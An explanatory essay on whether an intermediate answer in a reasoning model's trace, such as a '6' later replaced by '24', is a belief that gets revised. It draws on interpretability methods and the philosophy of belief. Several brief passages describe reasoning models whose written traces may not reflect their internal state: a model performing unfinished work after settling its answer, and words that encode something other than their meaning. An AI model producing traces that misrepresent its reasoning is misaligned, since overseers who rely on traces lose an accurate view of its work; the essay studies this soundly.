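# Whether an intermediate answer in a reasoning trace is a belief that can be revised

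## How a reasoning trace is produced and what an intermediate answer is

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it replies. This working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it often contains more than one answer to the question. For example, the model might write a number, then "wait", and then confirm the number or replace it. If a person did this, we would say they had checked their answer or changed their mind. Whether we can say the same of a model depends on what kind of thing the first number was.

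Here is an invented example, which no actual model wrote. The question is how many positive divisors 360 has, and the trace runs:

> 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, so 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 divisors. Wait, each exponent must first be raised by one: 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

The correct answer is 24, because a divisor of 360 can contain the prime 2 zero to three times (four options), the prime 3 zero to two times (three options), and the prime 5 zero times or once (two options). Leaving out the zeros gives 6. The 6 in this trace is an intermediate answer, meaning an answer to the whole question written before the reasoning ends. If the model then replies "24", that is its final answer. "Wait" is a revision phrase, and the replacement of 6 by 24 is a visible revision.

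### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out, returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

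$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where S₀ is the user's question, S_k is the text after k rounds, M is the model, and ⊕ means joining on the end. The "6" and the "Wait" both come out of this loop in the same way as every other word. The model cannot go back and erase anything, so it writes the 24 with the 6 still in view.

Inside each round are the hidden states. For every token in the sequence the model computes a long list of numbers, and it updates that list layer by layer:

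$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

Here h is the hidden state of one token after layer l, a is what the attention part of the layer adds, and f is what a small feed-forward network adds. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, examines a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

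Attention lets the model update a token's hidden state with information from the hidden states of the tokens before it, but not those after it. Only the final position can therefore draw on the whole text so far. When the model is about to write what follows "3 × 2 × 1 =", it draws on the hidden states at earlier positions, which may hold results that no word in the trace expresses.

In practice, the software saves part of these earlier computations in a store called the key-value cache so that the model need not repeat them every round. Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. They compare the model to a person who loses their memory every ten seconds and has just enough time to read a whiteboard and add one word before forgetting again. This person may do several sums in their head and write down only the last result, or use a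 shorthand that misleads anyone else who reads the board.

Information the model leaves unwritten can remain available to it, though the comparison can suggest otherwise. The same tokens always produce the same hidden states, and these are accessible at later positions whether or not the trace puts their content into words. So a model could in principle compute 24 in its hidden states, write "6", and still use the 24 a few tokens later.

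### How models learn to write "wait"

Ordinary training teaches a model to continue text. The long traces with checks and second attempts came with a further stage, and the best-documented case is that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how it trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. For each question the model produced sixteen outputs, each with a trace and a final answer. A rule-based checker rewarded a correct final answer and, with equal weight, the use of the required format. What the trace said earned nothing. The training method then compared each output with the rest of its group:

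$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is the reward and A, the advantage, determines whether training makes the output more likely or less.

Suppose four of sixteen outputs on the 360 question end in 24, and all sixteen follow the format. Each of the four has an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the other twelve about −0.6. Because the advantage applies to the whole output, a trace that goes straight to 24 gets the same advantage as one that first writes 6 and then corrects it. This reward therefore does not require an intermediate answer to be true, or to represent anything the model holds to be true.

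During this training, R1-Zero's outputs grew longer and its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point its use of "wait" jumped, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Reinforcement learning may have strengthened self-reflection rather than created it. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites earlier work that found self-reflection at epoch 0, before training could have had any effect.

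DeepSeek built R1, the successor to R1-Zero, to be more readable, and trained it on edited traces as well as by reinforcement learning. It took traces from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style. Another model then rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek wanted first-person traces that included reflection and verification, largely because users find them more engaging, so the "I" in "wait, I made a mistake" is partly a product decision. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 600,000 further reasoning samples, again keeping only correct ones. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the vivid patterns in the traces "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

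Many smaller models learned by imitation alone. DeepSeek fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 had produced, a process called distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives their sizes as 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A distilled model writes "wait" because R1 wrote it in similar places, but its revisions may still be more than copies. A model that has to predict where "wait" appears in another model's reasoning will predict better if it detects that the line before contains an error. Whether distilled models do this has to be tested by experiment, because the training method doesn't settle it.

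### Three readings of the "6", and a separate question about the 24

On the first reading, the 6 expresses the model's belief that 360 has six divisors, and the model gives up that belief when it writes "Wait". Whether a language model can have beliefs, and what it would take to revise one, depends on what a belief is, which philosophers dispute.

The 6 might instead express something provisional, such as a hypothesis. People doing sums on paper often write down a first result so that they can check it. Someone who then crosses it out has learned something but has not given up a belief, because they had not yet formed one.

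Or there may be no attitude behind the 6 at all. The training traces contain many passages in which a quick answer is followed by a "wait" and a better answer, and the model may simply be producing another such passage. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) come closest to this reading in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*. They argue that a person's "aha" signals a sudden change of internal state, whereas a model has no such state, because after it writes "aha" its next pass differs from the last only in having one more token to read. They are right that the model has no memory apart from the text. But the hidden states computed over that text can still differ systematically before and after an error comes to light, so their argument doesn't establish that nothing has changed. They also object to treating traces as a way for users to see the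 model's thinking, and explicitly exempt research into how the tokens help the model itself.

Levy and colleagues add a variant in which the words help the model compute its answer, but not in the way their English meaning suggests. They imagine a program that adds ten to each number it computes before storing it, then subtracts ten whenever it reads one back. The program gets the right result, but a person reading the stored numbers would misinterpret every one. A phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise encode something other than reconsideration. The 6 could then help the model reach 24 without being a claim about 360.

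A separate question is whether the 24 was already settled when the model wrote the 6. An answer is settled if further reasoning on the same information would not be expected to overturn it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model may hold its final answer internally while it goes on generating text that reads like unfinished work. If that happened here, the 6 was hardly a belief, and the model wrote "Wait" when the change had already happened or had never been needed. If the 24 was not settled, the model may have believed the 6, been testing it, or had no attitude to it.

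### Which sentences count

Many results in a reasoning trace are not intermediate answers. If the user asks how many divisors 360 has, "360 = 2³ × 3² × 5" is only a step, because the model uses it to find the number of divisors and never offers it as that number. Whether a result is an intermediate answer depends on the question. The incorrect result "6 divisors" is an intermediate answer here, but if the user had asked for the number of divisors of 360 plus the number of divisors of 100, it would be a step, and correcting it would not revise an answer. Counting intermediate answers therefore requires identifying the quantity the user asked for, then finding each place where the trace arrives at a value for it. Traces run to thousands of tokens, so researchers mostly use a second language model to find these places, and the instructions they give it differ.

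Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split each trace at paragraphs containing words such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively", then had a model extract the answer, if any, from each piece. Because the split depends on these revision phrases, a trace in which the answer changes from 6 to 24 without any of them could end up as a single piece.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) checked each line of a reasoning trace for a derivation of the quantity in question, and they call each result a candidate answer. Human raters accepted 94% of the 426 candidate answers that the method found in a sample of 100 traces.

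*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest definition. It defines an "answer proposal" as a sentence that contains an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop reasoning within a couple of sentences. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" counts, but "Maybe the answer is X" and "Let me make sure X is the correct answer" do not. A hedged sentence counts if the model also settles on the value in that sentence. Lines made up only of symbols are excluded, so "so 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 divisors" would probably qualify, but "3 × 2 × 1 = 6" would not. These rules suit a study of the moments when a model either stops or continues, where wrongly including a sentence does more harm than missing one. Measured against the researchers' own labels for mathematics problems, about 91% of the sentences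 the method picked were answer proposals, and it found about 79% of all the proposals.

A definition that excludes "maybe" leaves out the sentences that most openly present an answer as a hypothesis. The remaining sentences are the ones that sound most like commitments, so a finding about them cannot show that intermediate answers in general are commitments. A looser definition groups guesses with conclusions, which makes replacing a guess look the same as reversing a conclusion.

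### Probes, forced answering and steering

The wording of a trace is consistent with every one of these readings, so it can't be used to choose between them. Researchers have three main ways to look for evidence beyond the wording.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a model's hidden states. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on the hidden state at the end of a piece of trace to predict whether the intermediate answer in that piece was correct. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs on the hidden states of a trace so far to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

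Forced answering means cutting a trace short, for example right after "6 divisors", and prompting the model to answer immediately. With multiple-choice questions, the researcher can also read off the probability of each option. The model does a little more computation as it processes the prompt, so the method measures what the model can answer from that point, which may be more than it had worked out when the trace was cut.

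Steering changes a model's hidden states while it generates text, to test how they affect its behaviour. Cheng and colleagues, for example, averaged the hidden states at points where a model reported high confidence, subtracted the average at points where it reported low confidence, and added multiples of the difference to the hidden states as the model wrote. If the text changes, that direction in the hidden states can affect behaviour, though the model may not rely on it to the same degree without steering.

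Probing and steering require access to hidden states, which outsiders have only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Companies that offer a model only as a service release its text, and sometimes only part of that. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 hides its trace and at most shows a summary, so outsiders can't even count the intermediate answers. DeepSeek published R1 and models distilled from it, and much of the research uses these and a few other open model families. Boppana and colleagues worked mainly with R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, and Cheng and colleagues with three 32-billion-parameter models, one of them distilled from R1. Of the eight models Kang and colleagues studied, four were trained by reinforcement learning and four by distillation. Distilled models learned to revise from another model's text, so results from them may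 not carry over to models that developed revision under reward.

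## What a change of mind presupposes

People can change their minds about a question only if they have already made up their minds about it. To change one's mind is to replace one judgment on a question with another, and someone who has not yet answered the question has no judgment to replace. When she reaches an answer, she makes up her mind for the first time, even if she crossed out several numbers on the way. So if the 6 in the divisor trace expressed no judgment, replacing it with 24 was not a change of mind, even though the trace contains the word "wait".

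Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, also assumes that a person first forms one judgment and then self-consciously revises it. Everyday speech is looser. An agnostic who comes to believe in God may say she has changed her mind, though she had no belief either way before. But she may have concluded that the evidence doesn't decide the matter, and she can give up that conclusion. People also say "I keep changing my mind" when they waver over a menu. They may settle on a dish for a few seconds each time, or they may only mean that their preference keeps shifting. The argument doesn't require a judgment to last for any particular length of time, which matters for traces, where "wait" can follow an answer within a few words.

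### Five ways to replace a 6 with a 24

Suppose Ana has to find the number of divisors of 360. In each of these cases she first gives 6 and later replaces it with 24.

- A slip of the pen: Ana has worked out that the answer is 24, but her eye falls on another number and she writes 6. She notices and corrects it.
- An unfinished calculation: Ana lists the divisors in order, gets as far as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and notes "6" as her count so far. She carries on up to 360 and the count ends at 24.
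- A withdrawn guess: a friend wants a number at once, before Ana has worked anything out. She says 6, then does the calculation and takes it back.
- An abandoned hypothesis: Ana suspects that multiplying the exponents gives the number of divisors, which would make it 6. She tries the rule on 12, which is 2² × 3. The rule gives 2, but 12 has six divisors, so she drops the rule, finds the right one and gets 24.
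- A revised belief: Ana concludes that 360 has six divisors and moves on to the next exercise, which asks how likely a random whole number from 1 to 360 is to divide 360. She answers 6 in 360. Then she notices that 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 all divide 360, which already makes seven. She goes back and corrects both answers.

Only the revised belief is clearly a change of mind. Ana had finished with the question, relied on her answer in further work, and replaced it because she found a reason against it. When her pen slipped, she judged the answer to be 24 throughout and changed only what she had written. Her running count was never an answer, and the later total doesn't contradict it because the count was correct for what she had counted so far.

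Guesses and hypotheses are harder cases. Ana answered her friend only because the friend pressed her, so when she takes her answer back, she may be retracting something she said but never believed. She wrote down the rule about exponents to test it, and she was prepared for it to pass or fail. But a scientist who gives up a hypothesis she has defended for years does change her mind, because she had come to accept it.

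Someone who saw only a crossed-out 6 with a 24 beside it could not tell these cases apart. They would need to know whether Ana would have said "yes" if asked whether 6 was her answer, what she did with it next, and why she replaced it.

### Baier on correcting one's own judgment

Not every change of belief is a change of mind. A bump on the head can alter what someone believes, as Woodard points out, but the person has not changed their mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives more examples in "How to Change Your Mind" (in *Brainstorms*, 1978). You weren't born knowing that turtles can't fly, yet you never changed your mind about it. Someone who forgets an opinion loses it without changing their mind. Saul's mind certainly changes when he converts on the road to Damascus, but Dennett counts the change as something that happens to Saul rather than something he does.

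Dennett wrote the chapter as a reply to a draft by the philosopher Annette Baier. In the published version, *Mind and change of mind*, Baier (1979) asks what abilities a creature needs to change its mind. She argues that, besides intelligence in pursuing goals, it must be able to follow rules and standards, judge when and how they apply, and respond to training and criticism. It needs conventions, but it needs language only for what she calls "reason", the ability to criticise criticism itself. In a passage that Woodard quotes, Baier describes changes of mind as second thoughts that are judgments "revised to correct faults of judgment".

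Ana's revised belief fits this description, because she notices that her answer conflicts with a list of seven divisors and corrects it for that reason. But Baier seems to have wanted something narrower. According to Dennett, she thought the clearest cases were changes of mind about what to do, and she excluded corrections that involve no uncertainty. Once Ana has seen a seventh divisor, she has nothing left to weigh. On this reading, neither her correction nor most arithmetic corrections in a reasoning trace would be changes of mind.

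Woodard uses the term more broadly, to include fixing errors in earlier reasoning. Her usage is better for asking whether a first answer was a commitment. A person can be fully committed to a wrong sum, and correcting it easily once she sees the mistake doesn't show that she was undecided before.

### Dennett on belief and opinion

Dennett himself proposes that a change of mind is not a change of belief. He builds on a distinction between belief and assent that the philosopher Ronald de Sousa drew in *How to Give a Piece of Your Mind* (1971), though he warns that his account distorts the paper. In Dennett's version, humans share belief with animals, and it comes in degrees, so someone might believe a claim to degree 0.9 and its denial to degree 0.1. Assent is all or nothing, and only people do it, by accepting a sentence as true and adding it to their collection of truths.

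De Sousa compares assent to a bet in which only truth is at stake. A gambler considers how likely a horse is to win and how much the win would pay, and a person deciding whether to accept a sentence likewise weighs the chance of gaining a truth against the risk of accepting a falsehood. The comparison can be put in a formula, which is an illustration and not taken from de Sousa. Let c be the person's credence, meaning their degree of confidence from 0 to 1, g the value of accepting a truth, and l the cost of accepting a falsehood. Accepting is then the better bet when

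$$c\,g > (1-c)\,l, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If accepting a falsehood is four times as bad as accepting a truth is good, the threshold for acceptance is a credence of 0.8. A fall from 0.81 to 0.79 would reverse the decision to accept, while a much larger fall from 0.99 to 0.81 would not. Confidence can therefore change without changing the verdict. Dennett doubts that anyone could apply such a rule to themselves, since people can't inspect their own degrees of belief and have to wait and see what they decide.

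He uses "opinion" for the state that assent produces. To make up one's mind is to form an opinion, and to change one's mind is to change that opinion. He also differs from Baier over language. In his view, animals have beliefs but no opinions, because opinions are attitudes to sentences and animals have no sentences to accept or reject.

Dennett illustrates the difference with the purchase of a boat. He gives a broker a list of requirements, and the broker finds the *Molly B*, which meets them all. He still has to decide to buy her. The decision comes from his desires but isn't itself a desire, and it commits him. Afterwards he may have second thoughts or even stop wanting the boat, but he changes his mind only if he backs out of the deal. Similarly, someone's confidence in an opinion can rise and fall without the opinion changing. If Dennett is right, a drop in a model's confidence around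 the word "wait" would show at most that it was having second thoughts.

A change of verdict can therefore count as a change of mind even if no belief changes. Dennett describes a smoker who follows an argument that cigarettes are harmful, sincerely accepts the conclusion, and lights another cigarette. If he had previously denied the conclusion, he has changed his mind, because he has reversed his opinion. But his beliefs, which for Dennett are the states that directly predict behaviour, may not have changed.

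*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who sincerely affirm a claim whenever they think about it but whose spontaneous reactions and decisions suggest otherwise. It classes them as in-between cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. On that account, the smoker's change of verdict has taken him only part of the way to a new belief. This is a reason for caution about what he now believes, but it doesn't undermine Dennett's claim about his opinion, since something did change when he stopped denying the conclusion and started accepting it.

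A more serious worry is that if writing one sentence and then its opposite were enough for a change of mind, anything that produces text could change its mind. Dennett avoids this because he treats an opinion as a commitment that begins with an act of accepting and lasts until the person withdraws or loses it. Whether the 6 in a trace was an opinion would therefore depend on whether the model in any sense accepted it and was still relying on it when it wrote "wait". Neither the sentence alone nor a measurement of confidence can settle that.

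### Whether believing an answer closes the question

Many intermediate answers come just before a check. Whether such an answer can be a belief depends partly on whether one can believe an answer to a question while still trying to answer it.

Friedman (2019) argues in *Inquiry and Belief* that belief is a "settling" attitude. Someone who wonders where their keys are and comes to believe they are in the kitchen has settled the question for themselves, even if the keys are somewhere else. Degrees of belief don't settle questions in this way. Staffel, summarising the position in *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, writes that any degree of confidence in a claim is in principle compatible with suspending judgment about it. Friedman concludes that it is incoherent to believe a complete answer to a question while inquiring into that question.

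This is a norm about how attitudes ought to fit together, and people can violate it. If Ana keeps checking after writing 6, she might still believe the answer, because her attitudes might be incoherent. The same goes for a model that continues its reasoning. A measured confidence of 90% in the 6 wouldn't show that Ana or the model believed it either, since on Friedman's view the question might still be open.

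One objection is that people check things they believe. Someone who believes they locked the front door may still go back to try the handle. A defender of Friedman can reply that going back reopens the question, and that the person is only fairly confident while it is open. Staffel writes, in her account of how deliberation ends, that people typically need new relevant information or some suspicion about the quality of their original reasoning to change their minds after finishing. Such a suspicion could make a person stop treating an answer as settled before they have found anything wrong with it. So "wait" in a reasoning trace might mark the point where a belief lapses and inquiry begins again.

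Beliefs that close questions are useful partly because they make reasoning easier. *Settling the Unsettled*, Jackson's review of one of Staffel's books, describes how a person who relies on a belief treats it as true for the purpose at hand and ignores the small chance of error. Ana does this when she uses 6 to work out a probability in the next exercise. Her use of the answer is therefore evidence that she believes it, separate from the fact that she stopped reasoning about it.

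Other philosophers think belief requires much less. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, argue that believing a claim requires only thinking it likely, whereas asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. Part of their evidence is that "I don't believe it will rain" normally means "I believe it won't", but "I'm not certain it will rain" doesn't mean "I'm certain it won't". In this respect "believe" behaves like a word for a weak attitude. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, answers that English has several other expressions for attributing belief that fail the linguistic tests for weakness, so ordinary people may also have a concept of strong belief, even if "believe" and "think" stand for something weak.

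*A Puzzle About Weak Belief* criticises how the weak view treats beliefs in conditionals. It lists Holguín and Dorst and Mandelkern among the view's defenders, all of whom connect belief with guessing. In *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (2022), Holguín proposes roughly that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. In *Good Guesses* (2021), Dorst and Mandelkern treat guessing as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Guessing that 360 has six divisors is riskier than guessing that it has between one and a hundred, but much more informative, so a person may sensibly guess six even if that is probably wrong.

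Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a credence of 0.7 in the 6 in the trace and is about to check it. On Friedman's view, if the model's attitudes are coherent, it does not believe that 360 has six divisors, because the question is still open. It makes up its mind when it arrives at 24 and stops. If believing only requires thinking an answer likely, the 6 expresses a belief, which the model gives up when it writes 24. Suppose instead that its credence in 6 is 0.4, with 0.2 each for 12, 18 and 24. Then 6 is not likely, but it is still the best guess, so those who identify belief with a best guess could still call it a belief.

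Friedman's side can reply that if belief is a best guess, it changes too easily. Someone comparing several candidates would change their belief each time a different one moved slightly ahead. We would also need another word to distinguish Ana when she has just named a number for her friend from Ana when she has moved on to the next exercise. Defenders of weak belief can answer that English already has words for this difference, including "sure" and "concluded", and that "believe" never marked it. When Ana finds 24, she can truthfully say "I thought it was six", even if she was still checking.

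Both replies have force, but they concern the word "belief" more than the phrase "change of mind". If belief is weak, the 6 may well have been a belief, but the model need not have made up its mind, because a weak belief is compatible with leaving the question open. A defender of weak belief can therefore say that the model revised a belief when it replaced the 6 but didn't change its mind.

### A hand that changes direction

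Psychologists and neuroscientists can record changes of mind without asking people what they believe. In *Changes of Mind in Decision-Making*, Resulaj and colleagues (2009) showed people a cloud of flickering dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right. Each person indicated the direction by moving a handle to a target on that side. The dots disappeared as soon as the hand began to move, but on some trials the hand set off towards one target and then turned towards the other.

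The researchers explained these turns with a model in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold and triggers the first choice. Because the brain takes time to process what the eyes have seen, some evidence has not yet been added when the hand starts to move. This evidence can confirm or reverse the choice. A change of mind therefore doesn't require new information from outside, so the experiment is a useful comparison for reasoning traces, where the question stays the same.

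The start of the movement counts as the earlier commitment because, in this task, a person answers by moving towards a target. The commitment may still be slight. Someone might set off on a hunch, expecting to adjust on the way, and their first movement would then be closer to a guess than to a settled judgment. With reasoning models even this much is missing, because they aren't instructed to write a number only once they have chosen it. A model might write 6 for any of the reasons that Ana did.

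Stone and colleagues (2022), whom Woodard quotes, write that changes of mind often improve performance by correcting initial errors. But improvement isn't part of the definition, and Woodard accepts that people can change their minds for the worse. A model could therefore change its mind by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, and correcting a wrong answer might not count as a change of mind.

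### Conditions that experiments can test

A visible revision in a reasoning trace would be a genuine change of mind if it met five conditions. These conditions require a commitment, but it is a further question whether a model's commitment could amount to a belief.

1. Both answers must respond to the same question. Ana's running count of six fails this condition, and so does any intermediate result that a researcher mistakes for an answer to the whole question.

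2. The model must be committed to the first answer before the revision. Forced answering right after the 6 should yield 6, and if the model continues without checking, its later steps should rely on 6. The forced answer might only be a best guess. Reliance in later steps is better evidence that the model had closed the question.

3. The replacement must not have been settled already. Ana had 24 in mind when her pen slipped, so she had no judgment to revise. Nor would a model have one if it had settled on 24 before it wrote the 6.

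4. The commitment itself must change, at about the point where the text changes. Forced answers should switch from 6 to 24, and later steps should rely on 24. Lower confidence in the 6 is not enough, for the same reason that cold feet about a boat do not cancel the purchase.

5. The model must replace the answer because it has detected something wrong with it, or has found a better reason for another. This can go wrong, since people also revise correct answers after imagining a mistake. But over many traces, revisions should depend on the reasons available, and they should become more frequent when researchers plant an error in the reasoning. If researchers alter the hidden states directly until the answer flips, the change is more like the bump on the head.

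## Attitudes a reasoner can hold before reaching a conclusion

Someone halfway through a problem usually has some idea of the answer before she has made up her mind. If the 6 in the divisor trace was not a belief, it may have expressed an idea of this kind. Staffel, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, calls people's attitudes towards possible answers "transitional" while they are still reasoning, and calls the attitudes they end with "terminal". Other philosophers have described hypotheses, acceptances and suppositions, which can also come before a conclusion but work differently.

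### Fletcher and Una

In Staffel's first example, Manny has murdered someone and planted evidence against Fred. When Detective Fletcher first looks over the evidence, she becomes 90% confident that Fred is the murderer. Then she goes through it more carefully, notices that some of it doesn't fit, and realises that someone has framed Fred. Her confidence in his guilt falls to 2%, and she comes to believe that he is innocent. She learned no new facts in between, but she understood better what her evidence showed.

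Fletcher's 90% confidence that Fred was guilty was a transitional attitude, and her later 2% was a terminal one. Her initial suspicion was reasonable because the planted evidence was good and she had not yet seen its flaws. To illustrate this, Staffel imagines in *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* that Fletcher sees the evidence pointing to Fred and for that very reason infers the opposite. She then arrives at the correct 2% immediately, but without a good reason for it. Staffel proposes that a transitional attitude is rational if the person is using an acceptable method and the attitude fits both the evidence she has considered so far and how thoroughly she has considered it. She calls this *pro tem* rationality. A terminal attitude has to meet the stricter, traditional standard of fitting all the person's evidence.

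In the other example, Una is a beginner taking a logic test. She has to say whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever the truth values of its parts. She starts out 50% confident that it is. She writes out a truth table, which goes through every combination of truth values, and becomes 80% confident. She then checks the result by constructing a proof, which makes her virtually certain. In another version, she isn't sure she did the table correctly and starts on the proof, but she runs out of time and quickly writes "tautology" on the answer sheet.

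In that version Una never reaches a terminal attitude. She answers when she is 80% confident, though she had meant to become more confident first, and the examiner reads the same word that a student who was certain would have written. An answer given under pressure therefore shows at most what the person thought most likely. A model that is forced to answer is in the same position as Una.

Suppose a less careful student is also 80% confident after the truth table, but moves on to the next formula. Her confidence is terminal and Una's is transitional, even though both considered the same evidence in the same way, because only Una's procedure includes a proof. Staffel concludes that we can classify an attitude only by looking at the whole procedure, and she calls it an interesting empirical question how minds keep track of whether they have finished. The same question arises for reasoning models.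 If a model regularly solves a problem once and then checks the result, its first answer is a stage in a longer procedure, even if the model is 99% confident in it.

### Open questions and settled sub-questions

A reasoner can finish reasoning before the question is settled. In a variant of the murder case, a closer look at the evidence leaves Fletcher 50% confident that someone framed Fred. She can get no further by thinking, so she goes back to the scene and finds the evidence that clears him. Her 50% confidence was terminal because it concluded her reasoning about the evidence she had then, even though her inquiry continued. A model working on the divisor problem without tools can't gather more evidence. Everything it needs is in the question or in what it learned during training, so its reasoning resembles Una's.

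A person can also settle a smaller question while the main one stays open. Someone has left Camel cigarette butts at the murder scene, and Fred smokes Camels. But the butts have filters, and Fletcher has only ever seen Fred smoke Camels without them, so she becomes very confident that he didn't leave the butts. Her attitude about who left the cigarettes is terminal, even though she is still working out who the murderer is. Similarly, a model might be fully committed to "360 = 2³ × 3² × 5" while it is still working out how many divisors 360 has. So evidence that a model relies on an intermediate step doesn't show that it is committed to an intermediate answer.

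Staffel leaves belief off her list of transitional attitudes because she follows Friedman in taking belief to settle a question. A credence can be transitional because it leaves the question open. Suspended judgment can also be transitional, and Friedman (2015) notes in *Why Suspend Judging?* that many philosophers treat it as more than a lack of belief. But suspended judgment is neutral between the possible answers, so on its own it can't explain why a model would write 6 rather than 12.

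The exclusion of belief is the least secure part of the theory. Staffel tells readers who disagree with Friedman to substitute their own view of belief, and anyone who thinks belief is weak could say that Fletcher believed Fred was guilty when she was 90% confident. Staffel may since have moved in that direction. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a 2025 article titled "Are there transitional beliefs? – I think so?".

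### Stability, effects on other attitudes, and assertion

Terminal attitudes tend to last. Once Fletcher has cleared Fred, she will normally continue to think he is innocent. Transitional attitudes change as the reasoning progresses, and Staffel compares them to stepping stones that people leave behind on the way to a conclusion.

Attitudes held before reaching a conclusion also have less effect on what else a person thinks. When Fletcher concludes that Fred is innocent, she will reconsider who planted the evidence and which witnesses to trust. While she is still working through the case, it would waste effort to revise these opinions based on a figure that might change within the hour.

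People are also reluctant to assert or act on a transitional attitude. They may say "I can't tell yet" if asked for an answer too early, or name the likeliest answer and add that they still need to think. Staffel allows for exceptions where acting early carries little risk. At 90%, Fletcher might make sure that Fred can't destroy evidence, since this does little harm if Fred is innocent. Una acts on a transitional attitude because she has run out of time.

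In support of this reluctance, Staffel cites a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. If evidence costs nothing to obtain and use, a person can expect to do at least as well by taking it into account before she decides:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid E]\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

Here u(a) is the value of taking action a, and E is the evidence. The left side is the value she can expect if she sees E before choosing, and the right side is the value she can expect if she chooses without it. Suppose a correct answer earns Una one mark. If she answers when she is 80% confident, she can expect 0.8 marks, and a completely reliable check would raise this to 1. But the theorem is about new evidence, and Una's proof only helps her see what follows from what she already knows. The theorem therefore supports Staffel's point only to the extent that thinking harder about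 old evidence is like receiving new evidence.

These differences typically hold, but Staffel accepts that there are edge cases. A carefully considered attitude near the end of a long deliberation may be steadier than someone else's hasty conclusion. In a reasoning trace, wording is a particularly weak guide to whether an attitude is transitional. People qualify a transitional attitude when they report it to somebody else, but someone working on scrap paper just writes "6". So the 6 in "so 6 divisors" could still be transitional, even without a "maybe".

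### How a conclusion comes loose

A terminal attitude can become transitional again. Claire and Mallory have lunch and agree to split the bill equally with a 20% tip. Claire concludes that each of them owes $25, and Mallory concludes that it's $27. Claire is right, but when they compare results, neither knows who made the mistake. On Staffel's account, learning that Mallory disagrees "unmoors" Claire's conclusion, so $25 is again one candidate among others.

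For example, Claire might now give a credence of 0.48 to $25, 0.48 to $27 and 0.04 to some other amount. She can't stop there, because she knows the sum has a definite answer that she can find, so she does the calculation again. How much earlier work a person should redo depends on which steps are in doubt. Staffel discusses a detective called Sam, who has identified a jewel thief when a colleague reminds him how little he has slept. If Sam ruled out some suspects while he was still alert, he can keep those results and go over the rest after a nap.

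If "wait" puts the 6 in doubt in the same way, a model that recalculates and gets 6 again has reopened the question without changing its mind. But Claire had a reason to doubt her result, because Mallory's was different. A model that writes "wait" out of habit has no such reason, so we can't tell from the word whether its attitude has changed. Its situation would be like Claire's only if something in its hidden states had detected a sign of error.

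Staffel has described the relation between transitional and terminal attitudes in different ways. In 2019 she preferred to say that one attitude can play two roles. Someone who finishes reasoning with a credence of 0.7 and then reopens the question still has that credence, but it now serves as a starting point for more reasoning. In 2023 she compared the two to species of one genus. *Suspension in Inquiry* treats transitional attitudes as a distinctive type, and Staffel concedes there that she has doubled the number of attitudes. Her book *Unfinished Business* (2025) has a chapter on how to categorise attitudes, sets *pro toto* rationality alongside *pro tem* rationality, and applies the theory to learning in logic, where new insight comes without new evidence. If the attitudes differ only in role, a probe that measures confidence can't detect the difference, and researchers have to look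 at what the model does next. If they differ in kind, hidden states might differ too, even at equal confidence.

### Whether reasoning creates its own evidence

The main objection to transitional attitudes is that we don't need them. One could say that when Una completes her truth table, the table adds to her evidence, and 80% is the credence her evidence now supports. Each credence along the way would then be an ordinary terminal attitude based on the evidence she has at the time, and further reasoning would be a way of collecting more evidence.

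Staffel replies that this confuses having evidence with seeing what it shows. Fletcher can say that the evidence seemed at first to point to Fred but that she then realised it didn't. If reasoning created new evidence, she would be wrong to say this, because her earlier evidence really would have pointed to Fred and a different body of evidence would have cleared him.

*Suspension in Inquiry* adds that the objection leads to a regress. Suppose that to be justified in a conclusion, a person must see that her total evidence supports it, and that this insight then becomes part of her evidence. She now needs a new insight into what the enlarged evidence supports. That insight enlarges her evidence again, so she can never finish.

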